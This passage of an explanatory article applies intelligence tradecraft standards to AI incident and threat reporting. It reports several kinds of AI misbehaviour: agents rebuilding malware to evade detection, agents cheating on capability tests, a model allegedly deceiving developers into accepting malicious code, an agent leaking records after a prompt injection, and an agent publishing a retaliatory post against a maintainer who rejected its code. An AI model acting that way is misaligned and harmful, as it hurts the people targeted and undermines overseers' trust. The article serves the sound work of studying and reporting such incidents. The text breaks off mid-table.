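# Applying intelligence tradecraft standards to AI incident and threat reporting

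## What is being reported, and what the intelligence standards require

An AI incident is an event of alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system, such as a crash involving a self-driving car or a fraud that uses a cloned voice. An AI threat report is an account, usually published by an AI company or a security company, of malicious use of AI or harmful behaviour by AI systems. People who write incident and threat reports draw conclusions from partial evidence, and other people act on those conclusions. Intelligence analysts have done the same job for much longer. In the United States they follow a written standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), for describing sources, expressing doubt and separating information from opinion. No AI company or incident database has to follow it, though some threat analysts outside government already do.

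### An incident entry and a threat case study

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of AI incidents. One of its early entries covers the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The database's editors collect published sources and write a short summary, but do not investigate the incidents themselves. Each entry has fields for the system's alleged developer and alleged deployer, the harmed party and the systems involved. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that the database records publicly documented allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". The database also includes near misses. In one example in the guide, a bank employee steps in when the target of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money. If five newspapers covered that scam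 call, the database would hold one entry with five reports attached.

People who write threat reports have usually seen more of the activity they describe than people who write incident reports. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of activity that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, an actor that Anthropic labels GTG-20006 used Claude in an espionage campaign against Ukrainian and other European governments. Whenever a security product detected the actor's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations. It called its attribution "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", which is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments place inside Russia's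 foreign intelligence service. Anthropic warns that its published cases are not typical of misuse, because it picked the most notable and novel ones.

Anthropic hopes that the report will help other developers spot similar patterns on their own platforms and give governments and civil society a clearer view of emerging threats. A network defender might use it to decide whether to block a domain, and a foreign ministry might use it to decide whether to publicly accuse another state. A legislator deciding whether some kind of harm is common enough to regulate might use the incident database instead. Hardly any of these readers can see the account logs behind a case study, so, much like a minister reading a classified assessment, they must decide how far to trust it from what the analysts wrote.

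### Where the directive came from

American intelligence had analytic standards before 2001. According to CENTRA Technology's conference report *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), George H. W. Bush issued a set in 1976 as head of the CIA. The government did not start a programme to rate finished analysis against criteria until 2006.

The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform*, an opinion piece, traces the adoption of community-wide standards to two intelligence failures. The agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October 2002 they judged that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found neither the stockpiles nor the revived programme. Iraq is the closer parallel to AI reporting, because much of that failure came from how analysts weighed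 thin sources and how firmly they stated their conclusions. In Britain, the 2004 Butler report on the intelligence behind the invasion led to a new Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office had established common standards for about a dozen organisations by 2018, according to CENTRA Technology.

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004. The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and required it to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and in keeping with "proper analytic tradecraft". Tradecraft is the profession's word for its working methods. Those five requirements became, almost word for word, the five standards of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. ODNI issued the first version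 on 21 June 2007, and Director James Clapper signed a revision on 2 January 2015. The revision added the standard on visual information, after President Obama had begun to take his intelligence briefings on an iPad.

One later amendment expanded the role of the analytic ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias, and another made yearly training mandatory. The amended text of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) keeps the standards as Clapper signed them.

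Congress has since added requirements related to the directive without rewriting it. In December 2025, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) added an annual survey of intelligence staff on objectivity and turned the yearly training into a stand-alone course, which must cover how to report problems under ICD 203. A bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the directive into statute for all-source intelligence products, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The provision was still a proposal when the committee published that report in August 2026. The same bill would abolish several offices and councils set up under the Director of National Intelligence, so the standards could become law while some of the institutions that developed alongside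 them disappear. Myre (2026), in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, reports that critics believe President Trump is dismantling much of what the government built after 2001.

### What the directive requires

ICD 203 sets five standards for analysis. It must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine tradecraft standards. These nine require analysts to do the following. A dagger marks those that matter most for AI incident and threat reports.

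1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.†
2. Express the uncertainty in major judgments, and explain where it comes from.†
3. Distinguish the underlying information from assumptions and judgments.†
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations.†
5. Be relevant to the reader, and address what the findings imply.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message first.
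7. Explain how a judgment differs from, or agrees with, earlier published ones.†
8. Make the most accurate judgments that the information allows.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

The seventh standard is easy to overlook, but it matters here because AI companies publish reports in series. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and in its 2026 report it states that an operating model it first documented in November 2025 "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". An intelligence analyst making that claim would have to explain what had changed, and whether the change in judgment came from new evidence or different reasoning.

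The unmarked standards also matter, especially the eighth, which keeps the others from becoming an excuse for vagueness. ODNI writes that analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". A threat report that hedged every sentence would fail ICD 203, as would one that hedged nothing. Under the directive, analysts apply the standards in a way that suits the product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. A database summary of some 500 characters has no room for a full discussion of alternatives, but it can still identify allegations as allegations.

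### The basic terms

An **observation** is what a source directly recorded or saw, such as a log entry, a transcript or a court filing. ICD 203 calls this "underlying intelligence information". An **assumption** is a supposition an analyst uses to frame or support an argument. A **judgment**, or inference, is a conclusion the analyst draws from observations, analysis and assumptions.

Another of Anthropic's cases contains an observation, a judgment and an assumption. The observation is that a criminal registered a web domain that imitated the French national police. Anthropic judges that the domain served as branding for a shop selling stolen card data and was not meant as phishing bait, and it marks this as a judgment with the words "we believe". It also assumes, without saying so, that the criminal had no other use for the domain that Anthropic could not see.

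**Attribution** is a judgment about who carried out an act, or which system produced it, but it can look like a fact once a report gives the actor a name. The wording in the GTG-20006 case is fairly careful, but "consistent with" is a weak claim because evidence can be consistent with several groups at once. A reader would want to know which other groups Anthropic considered and why it ruled them out.

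An **indicator of compromise** is a technical trace, such as a file hash or a domain name, that others can use to look for the same intrusion. The fake police domain is an example. Outsiders can test indicators more readily than any other part of a threat report, because a defender can search a network for them without trusting the author's account of who was behind the attack. In ICD 203, "indicator" alone means a future sign that would lead analysts to change a judgment.

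**Likelihood** is how probable it is that an event happened or will happen, and ICD 203 provides a seven-band scale of words for it. A **confidence level** (low, moderate or high) expresses how solid the basis for a judgment is. A judgment can rate high on one and not on the other. Somebody who has examined a coin and tossed it a thousand times can say with high confidence that the next toss has an even chance of heads. An analyst relying on a single anonymous tip might judge, with low confidence, that an event almost certainly took place. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them. Anthropic gives neither for its attribution of GTG-20006.

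### Use outside government

The clearest adopter is the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit whose threat team writes for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The Center's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* ties the team's wording to ICD 203 and to ICD 206, a companion directive on sourcing dated 22 January 2015 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* list. The team reproduces the government's likelihood scale and adds its own definitions of confidence levels, which ICD 203 mentions without defining each one. High confidence generally means high-quality information from multiple sources, most or all of them trustworthy, with little or no conflict among them. Moderate confidence means credible and plausible information that lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher rating.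 Low confidence means information that is scant, questionable, fragmented or poorly corroborated.

The Center's confidence levels depend only on the number, variety and reliability of sources, whereas ICD 203 also allows confidence to rest on the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The Center's levels are therefore easier for an outsider to check, but awkward for an AI developer, whose best evidence may be a single very high-quality source, its own logs.

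Analysts who may never read the directive can learn the same ideas from templates. Zeltser's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Report Template* has analysts state a confidence level for every finding and name what they could not see. It treats "We saw spearphishing emails" as a raw observation, not a finding. Several clues to an attacker's identity count as one if they all trace back to the same source.

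Zeltser also leaves out some of the directive's formal mechanics to keep the template practical, and two of these departures matter. First, the template uses likelihood mainly for forecasts, so an attribution normally carries a confidence level but no probability. ICD 203 has no such restriction, and "this group probably did it" is a valid judgment about a past event. Second, the template makes the section on competing hypotheses optional, and Zeltser notes that analysts often keep that work in their own files. When a report omits the section, readers see the chosen explanation but can't tell how strong the alternatives were.

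ODNI sponsored a conference on the subject on 11 February 2020, with speakers from government, universities and business. According to CENTRA Technology, they agreed that the sectors have only limited tradecraft in common, but that the concepts underlying ICD 203 apply across sectors. Participants described the directive as an ethical document that sets out the characteristics analysis should have without prescribing a method. On that reading, an AI company could meet the standards with procedures very different from an intelligence agency's.

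The conference also heard that some in the intelligence community feared the standards had become a box-checking exercise or hindered critical thinking. The Cipher Brief's contributor similarly worries about tradecraft turning into a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". A company that copied only the vocabulary of the standards would have the same problem.

### Three practical questions

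For someone writing or reading an AI report, the standards come down to three practical questions: how to express confidence so that a reader can tell a well-supported claim from a guess, how to separate observation from inference when a single sentence often holds both, and how to make clear what a figure counts. In the GTG-20006 case, the figure of more than 20 organisations covers targets in the actor's planning, reconnaissance and live operations, so an organisation on a planning list and one whose mail the actor stole can each add one to the total.

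ICD 203 gives the least direct help with limiting vendor bias, which can arise when a report's author also sells a product that the report bears on. At the 2020 conference, the chairman of the National Intelligence Council based the case for trusting intelligence analysis on national service, impartiality and transparency, and contrasted national service with work for personal gain or profit. An AI company can be as transparent, but it cannot claim to have no stake in the outcome. For example, Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and points out that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain the finding, but attackers may also have had less access to those models, or Anthropic may have missed some of the misuse. Only Anthropic holds the records that could settle the question.

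## Describing sources and how much they could see

When only one company holds the records of an incident, readers depend on that company's description of them. ICD 206, the companion to ICD 203, sets out how analysts should describe their sources. A good description covers what a source could not see as well as what it saw. This matters in AI reporting because the developer of a model and the victim of an attack often see different parts of the same event.

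### What ICD 206 requires

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* is the full text of ICD 206. It requires analysts to add a numbered citation wherever a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on a source. The citation lets a reader find the source. A separate **source descriptor**, a brief narrative that should preferably appear in the main text, explains how good the source is. Five of the factors it can cover are especially useful for AI reports:

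- **Access:** whether the source was in a position to know. A developer has direct access to the text on its own platform and usually none to a victim's servers.
- **Validation:** whether anyone has checked the source. A log that an outside investigator has examined is worth more than a company's summary of it.
- **Motivation:** why the source is providing the information. A plaintiff may want damages, and a company may want to reassure its customers.
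- **Possible bias:** what might tilt the account even if the source is honest.
- **Currency:** how old the information is. Developers change their products without renaming them, so a finding from January may not hold for the system of the same name in June.

ODNI also lists deception. A user who falsely tells a model they are an authorised security tester leaves a log that is authentic and complete but misleading about who they are.

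A **source summary statement** describes the strengths and weaknesses of a report's sources as a whole, which sources matter most to the key judgments, and where sources corroborate or contradict one another. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them. They can expose problems that endnotes hide, such as when a report has nine solid sources for minor points but one shaky source for its main claim.

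Published intelligence is a poor model here, because ICD 206 has agencies remove sourcing information before they release a product to the public. AI companies must also protect things like customers' privacy and their own detection methods, but a company can usually disclose that it reviewed six weeks of account logs without endangering either. In a crisis, ICD 206 lets agencies issue a product without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. A company that needs to warn others quickly could do the same. Agencies must also keep a record of sources that might change or disappear, such as web posts and chat transcripts, for at least a year.

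A supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, deals with open sources. According to Pangea Research, it covers how to cite a social media post, document the use of an AI tool and handle data that a commercial provider has repackaged.

### The Admiralty code

Some organisations compress the description of a source into a letter and a number. British naval intelligence developed one such system, the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. The letter grades the source, mainly on its past record, and the number grades the piece of information, mainly on how well it fits what other sources report.

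| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: no basis for a grade | 6: no basis for a grade |

Raters should assign the two grades independently, because a good source can pass on a dubious rumour (A4) and a known liar can say something that others confirm (E1). F is the grade for a source with no track record, so it is not worse than an E.

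Raters tend not to keep the two scales separate. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise in which 87 per cent of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74 per cent of the ratings. Irwin and Mandel suggested in 2019 that raters are comfortable choosing B2 because it marks information as worth having without sounding overconfident. In a follow-up to the army exercise, officers on an intelligence course differed from the school's answer about 15 per cent of the time on reliability and 49 per cent on accuracy (the army's name for the number grade), and giving them a flow chart did not help.

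To test how officers read the grades, Samet gave 37 army captains 100 pairs of conflicting reports about which of two camps the enemy would attack. One report might be graded A3 and the other C1. The captains sided with the report that had the better number 72 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent when they repeated the task two weeks later. When asked for probabilities, they gave a report from a "fairly reliable" source a 57 per cent chance of being true on average, but individual answers ran from 40 to 80 per cent. Only ten of the 37 followed the army manual's instruction to treat the two scales as independent.

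Samet found that the captains did largely agree on how to rank the 25 combinations of grades, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains' rankings. The code seems to work reasonably well for ranking reports, but badly for showing how much better one report is than another. Samet suggested replacing both scales with a single number for the likelihood that a report is true.

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Unlike Samet's captains, these participants mostly gave the two grades similar weight when they judged how accurate a piece of information was. When they judged how trustworthy it was, they usually gave more weight to the source's grade. The results may differ from Samet's because he attached the grades to a plausible report of an attack, while Kelly and colleagues showed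 only the codes.

Kelly and colleagues also cast doubt on a 2023 finding by Mandel and colleagues that people were less consistent when they reread mismatched codes such as A5 than matched ones such as A1. Under a different scoring rule, that pattern did not appear in the new experiments or in the old data. Kelly and colleagues regard the question as open.

The code fits AI reporting badly. A developer may be an excellent source on what its model wrote and a weak one on who was typing, but the code gives each source a single letter. Many incidents come to light through people with no track record, who would all receive an F. The top credibility grade requires confirmation from another source, which may not exist if only the developer has logs. The practice of assessing the source and the claim separately is still useful, and writers can do it in ordinary sentences.

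### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's account logs | Prompts, outputs, tool use and their timing | Effects on a victim's network; the user's real identity; work done with other tools |
| Victim forensics | Which machines an intruder reached and what data left | Whether the intruder used AI, and which model |
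| Shared chat link | The text of a conversation on the provider's own site | Hidden settings that shaped the replies; whether anyone acted on them |
| Screenshot | That someone circulated an image of an exchange | Whether the exchange happened, and what preceded it |
| Court filing | What a party alleges or admits, and when | Whether a disputed allegation is true |
| News story | Interviews, documents and context from several parties | Whether the reporter checked the central claim or repeated it |
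| Grade from another AI model | How a written account scores against a rubric | Anything missing from that account |

Suppose an AI agent writes that it has copied a company's password database. The developer's log proves that the model wrote the sentence. If the agent ran a command and received the output, the log should also contain that output, which is better evidence than the agent's claim. But only the victim can check whether the passwords were real or came from a decoy. The victim sees malware and network traffic that may look much the same whether a person or a model produced them. A report based on only one of these sources should state what it can't establish without the other.

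Logs can also help explain why an agent went wrong, because they may include its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Investigators could use this reasoning to work out how a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads) succeeded. Public databases usually lack these logs because reporting is voluntary and developers consider the logs sensitive.

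Shared chat links are harder to fake than screenshots, but users can delete them. The Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for AI misbehaviour in chats that people post online, has to work with such material.

A grade from an AI model is an opinion about someone's account of an event, so it cannot corroborate the event. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database by severity and other criteria. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. A test that small can reveal gross disagreement, but it cannot establish how often the models misjudge unusual cases. Similarly, Atherton and McGregor warn the database's editors that a result from software for detecting AI-generated media may not be enough to state as fact that AI generated something.

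### How the AI Incident Database ranks sources

Editors of the AI Incident Database choose one source to establish each new record. They call it the baseline report, and it need not be the earliest. Atherton and McGregor set out this order of preference:

1. A primary public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing, an official investigation or a company disclosure.
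2. An independent report with clear sourcing, enough detail and a stable public address.
3. A specialist or local source with facts unavailable elsewhere.
4. A firsthand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

Between sources of similar quality, editors take the earliest one that is not behind a paywall.

A company's disclosure about its own product therefore ranks above independent journalism. That order makes sense for a database that needs a document to establish what happened and when, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide whom to believe about fault. Atherton and McGregor note that primary sources can be authoritative about an institution's actions "while remaining self-protective about responsibility". They think the strongest records often combine primary documents with journalism.

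Editors judge a source's independence by considering whether it is the alleged developer, the deployer, the harmed party, a regulator, an opposing party or a journalist. They ask separately whether the source establishes the AI system's involvement, the harm and the date. A hospital, for example, could be a good source on a patient's injury without knowing which model was running in the device.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

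METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a good example of open sourcing and its limits. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, collects cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Its catalogue held 44 in June 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the same total in covering proposals METR published on 28 July.

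| Origin of the cases | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (documents published with new models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared a case anonymously | 2 |

METR explains that it found the public cases by having an AI agent search public documents for incidents with enough detail. It had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests, and picked the 18 test cases that looked most interesting in a quick review. It provides transcripts from those tests and links to the public cases. It also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

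The quality of the evidence varies a lot across the 44. METR has transcripts for its own tests, but for many of the public cases it has only what the developer chose to publish. Readers know least about the two anonymous cases, which came from companies in METR's risk assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) names the participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and describes more direct access to non-public information than in earlier outside evaluations. A source descriptor for the anonymous cases could specify whether METR read the transcripts or heard a summary, without identifying either company.

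One of METR's findings depends heavily on what its sources could see. No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44. But an agent that did erase its traces would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue, so the finding holds for the known cases but is weak evidence about cases outside the catalogue.

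METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to place incidents within four broad severity tiers, and seven of the incidents come from that model's own system card, which raises the concern that the model was grading its own conduct. METR publishes the rubric, prompts and scores, so readers can repeat the scoring with another developer's model.

In July, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder. This would let investigators see more than a transcript, which records what an agent did on one occasion. They could run the model again to learn how often it does the same thing and what triggers the behaviour.

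### Circular reporting

Circular reporting occurs when a claim from one source reaches readers by several routes and so appears to have several sources. For example, a developer announces that it has stopped an attack, a news agency summarises the announcement, and forty outlets rewrite the agency's story. The developer then cites the coverage as confirmation in its next report. Intelligence agencies know how damaging a single bad source can be. A significant part of the evidence for invading Iraq came from the fabrications of one informant, code-named Curveball.

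Samet asked whether a report should still earn the Admiralty code's top accuracy grade if a few sources "confirm" one another by repeating the same highly improbable claim. Analysts can partly guard against this by following ICD 206's instruction to cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. Atherton and McGregor similarly tell editors to avoid rewrites that add no reporting. The number of reports attached to an incident in their database measures press attention, and readers should not mistake it for corroboration.

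Analysts should count independent sources separately for each claim. An article that quotes a developer on the attacker's identity and a victim on the stolen files has two sources, but only one for each claim. For each claim, analysts should trace every article to the person or record that supplied it, merge the articles that share an origin, and then ask whether each remaining source could have directly observed what the claim describes. An outside expert who reviews the developer's logs adds an independent judgment but not an independent observation, so the expert and the developer may make the same mistake if the logs are incomplete. When an article cites only unnamed "people familiar with the matter", it is safer not to count them as an additional source.

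### A model source statement

In this invented incident, an AI agent at a shipping company, Orrin Freight, emailed customer records to a stranger after reading a message with hidden instructions. The agent used a model from a developer called Calder.

> Two independent sources support the finding that 212 customer records left Orrin's systems on 4 March: Orrin's mail server records, which an outside forensic firm examined, and the email itself, which the recipient gave to police. Orrin hired the firm and faces a lawsuit, so Orrin has a reason to minimise the loss. The finding that hidden instructions caused the agent to send the records depends on one source, Calder's logs of prompts, outputs and tool use. Analysts read the complete logs for 4 March but only Calder's summary for the two days on either side. The logs do not show what the agent did inside Orrin's own software, and Calder has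 a commercial interest in blaming Orrin's settings. Of 17 news articles, 15 only repeat Calder's statement of 9 March. The other two quote Orrin employees, who say that the agent could send email without human approval. The customers allege negligence in their court filing but offer no further evidence of the cause. Analysts disregarded a widely shared screenshot of the agent's reply because they could not trace its origin. The information is current to 20 March, and Calder has since updated the model. The most important missing evidence is Orrin's software records, which Orrin has declined to release.

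## Separating what was observed from what was inferred

The statement "A criminal group used an AI model to write the malware" looks like a single fact but contains several claims, and perhaps only one of them came from a log. Even when a report describes its sources well, readers need to know which claims were observed and which the analyst inferred.

In ICD 203's third tradecraft standard, ODNI expects analysts to mark assumptions and judgments as such. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how a wrong assumption would affect a judgment and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgment.

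Suppose a developer finds a phishing kit in a customer's chat history and concludes that the customer attacked a bank with it. The linchpin assumption is that the person who asked for the kit also used it. If that is wrong, banning the customer stops a supplier but leaves the attacker still active. An advertisement offering the kit for sale would be an indicator that the assumption is wrong.

### The chain of inferences

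A full account of an AI incident or threat usually makes some or all of seven claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Good evidence | Weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| An artefact exists, such as a file, video or post | The original, with a record of where it came from | A description or an untraceable screenshot |
| AI produced it | Generation logs or an admission | A detection tool's score, or a style that looks like AI |
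| A named model produced it | The developer's logs or the user's account records | The model's popularity |
| AI made a difference to the harm | A comparison with what would have happened without AI | The mere presence of AI |
| AI did a stated share of the work | A definition of the work and a count of who did each part | An impression from reading the logs |
| A named actor was behind it | Account records and infrastructure that lead to that actor | Language, time zone or choice of target |
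| The actor or the model had a stated intent | Instructions, private messages or repeated tests | The effect of the act |

Evidence for one claim often gives little support to the next. A developer's logs may prove that its model wrote a script, but they don't show that the attacker needed the model, because a search engine might have turned up an equally good script. Anyone who claims that AI is behind 80 per cent of ransomware attacks needs evidence of AI use in each attack counted. Anthropic's 2025 attribution of an espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group needs different evidence from its account of what Claude did in the campaign.

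Small doubts also add up. If an analyst gives each of the seven claims a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all seven are true is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent. The account is then more likely than not to contain an error, even though each claim can look safe. But the claims do not always depend on one another. An analyst can be sure who ran a campaign and have no idea which model they used, so it is more useful to state the doubt about each claim than about the account as a whole.

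### How the AI Incident Database words its records

Editors of the AI Incident Database turn other people's claims into short entries. Atherton and McGregor have them keep reports separate from incident records. A report is a source document, and editors preserve its wording even when the headline is exaggerated. An incident record is the editors' own summary, and they should not base its scope on a source's headline. Editors have to attribute their own inferences or leave them out. A reader who doubts a summary can check it against the attached reports.

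An event belongs in the database only if an AI system played an important part in it. Editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the main cause, and inclusion does not mean that the system was defective or that its developer broke the law. If a company gathers employee data for an AI project and leaks it through ordinary access controls, the event does not belong in the database, because AI played no part in the leak.

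The but-for test requires a judgment about what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody observed. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, drew on more than 750 incidents and conceded that this may be impossible to determine. Even developers may not know enough, because their logs can be incomplete or corrupted. The word "probably" in the test lets editors apply it despite this uncertainty, but the finished record doesn't show whether the answer was obvious or a close call.

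Atherton and McGregor match the wording of a record to the status of the evidence:

| What editors have | How they word it |
|---|---|
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| A company's admission | The admitted event as fact, with caution about any disputed cause or harm |
| A finding by a court or regulator | The finding as fact, naming the body where useful |
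| A settlement without an admission | Still as an allegation |
| A dispute over whether AI made something | As the view of whoever reached it |

They also forbid editors to guess the developer, for example by entering OpenAI or Google because an image has a familiar style or because most people use those companies' products. If the sources do not name the developer, the editor can enter a general class, such as "chatbot developers", or leave the name out. Researchers count entries by developer, so a guess in one record could later end up in a statistic. For influence operations, editors may use terms such as "state-linked" only when the source's own evidence supports them, and an account's language or favourite themes are not enough to establish state control.

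When later reporting undermines a central claim, for instance by showing that a forensic report was forged, editors should revise the record to show the doubt. If they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the event. Under ICD 203, analysts should also say in advance what would change their minds.

Atherton and McGregor do not provide a graded confidence level. There is a good case for leaving it out. The editors do not investigate incidents, and a grade of "high" could look like the verdict they say they are not giving. Graders may also disagree. In MIT's ten-incident pilot, two experts independently rated harm severity from identical reports, which is a different task from rating confidence. Their ratings had a weighted kappa of only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

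The argument against using "reportedly" is that it can cover both a single social media post and a dozen careful investigations. Such wording also follows legal status more closely than strength of evidence, so a thoroughly documented harm can stay "alleged" for years while a lawsuit continues. A researcher who wants only the well-supported cases has to go back to the reports and grade the evidence in each one.

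The database's Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy offers a possible compromise. Its labels describe what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", and save the supporting passage along with their reasoning. Other experts can then upgrade or downgrade a label, according to Paeth and colleagues, who had 188 incidents labelled this way in 2024. Two levels of confidence are crude, but applying them separately to the AI's involvement, the developer and the harm would show readers where the doubt lies, which a single grade for the whole incident could not do.

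### Automated labels at the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor in which language models do most of this work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process in use since November 2024:

1. A news service groups articles into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI on an average day.
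2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and rates the severity, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.

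The OECD does not independently verify the news articles behind its entries. It marks the summaries as AI-generated, and each entry has an AI-generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident or hazard. This explanation is more useful than a label alone because readers can follow the reasoning and reject it. But it is based only on news articles, and its wording can be much more confident than they justify.

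The OECD entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* covers more than 300 incidents that the Loss of Control Observatory counted in July. Its summary describes AI systems that "escaped user control, lied, ignored instructions, or acted harmfully". Its explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms and describes them as "direct and significant". The Observatory works from chats posted online. The entry does not show which incidents involved an injury, or whether anyone confirmed one.

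The majority vote has a similar weakness, because five rewrites of one news agency story can count as five votes for the same label. The OECD also adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events, so a retraction published a week later might never appear in the entry it corrects.

### Words of intent

Lying means saying something known to be false in order to make someone believe it. A transcript can show that a model produced a false statement, but it rarely shows whether the model had the correct information or what the false statement was for. Saying that a model "schemed" is a still bigger claim, because it implies a hidden plan.

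*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with the ape-language experiments of the 1960s and 1970s. In one project, a chimpanzee called Nim seemed to combine signs into sentences, until his trainers studied videotapes of him and found he was often copying their signs. The paper argues that scheming research is repeating some of the same methodological mistakes, and that the topic invites motivated reasoning. It does not argue that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models, and it acknowledges that some of the research is good.

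When a report hedges an inference, readers still need to know what was observed. In July 2026, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The AI Incident Database attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5, "many allegedly involving deceptive attempts to manipulate real developers" into accepting malicious code. Readers can tell from "allegedly" that the claim came from someone else, but they still don't know what the model did. A better description would include the messages the model sent, what was false or missing in them, and who judged them deceptive.

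Banning such words altogether would be a mistake. "The model produced a false statement" could describe a random error or a falsehood that reliably gets the model past a safety check, and a defender needs to know which. Evidence that the model had access to the correct answer makes a random error less likely. The model's written reasoning may also help, though it does not always reflect what produced the output. The best evidence comes from running the model many times and finding that the false statement appears when it would help the model reach a goal but not otherwise.

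### The matplotlib episode

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, one of its volunteer maintainers, Scott Shambaugh, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands the code to take part in each contribution. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. A post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity then appeared on the agent's blog. He described what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog.

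The main statements in his account can be sorted as follows.

| Statement | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The post appeared after Shambaugh rejected the agent's code | Observation | Public web pages |
| The agent's account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the post came 8 hours in | Observation | Activity data from GitHub, the site that hosts the code |
| A person claiming to be the operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand | Observation, but only that the person said so | An anonymous statement on the agent's blog |
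| The personality file that the operator released is the one the agent was using | Assumption | The agent published a matching copy, without the last few lines |
| An AI system wrote the post | Judgment | Its speed, style and invented details |
| Nobody directed the attack | Judgment | The activity data, the operator's denial and the agent's later apology |
| The personality file primed the agent to retaliate | Judgment | Lines such as "Don't stand down" |
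| The agent was trying to shame Shambaugh into accepting its code | Judgment about intent | The content of the post |
| The operator left the agent running for six more days out of curiosity | Judgment about intent | The operator called the project a social experiment but did not explain the delay |

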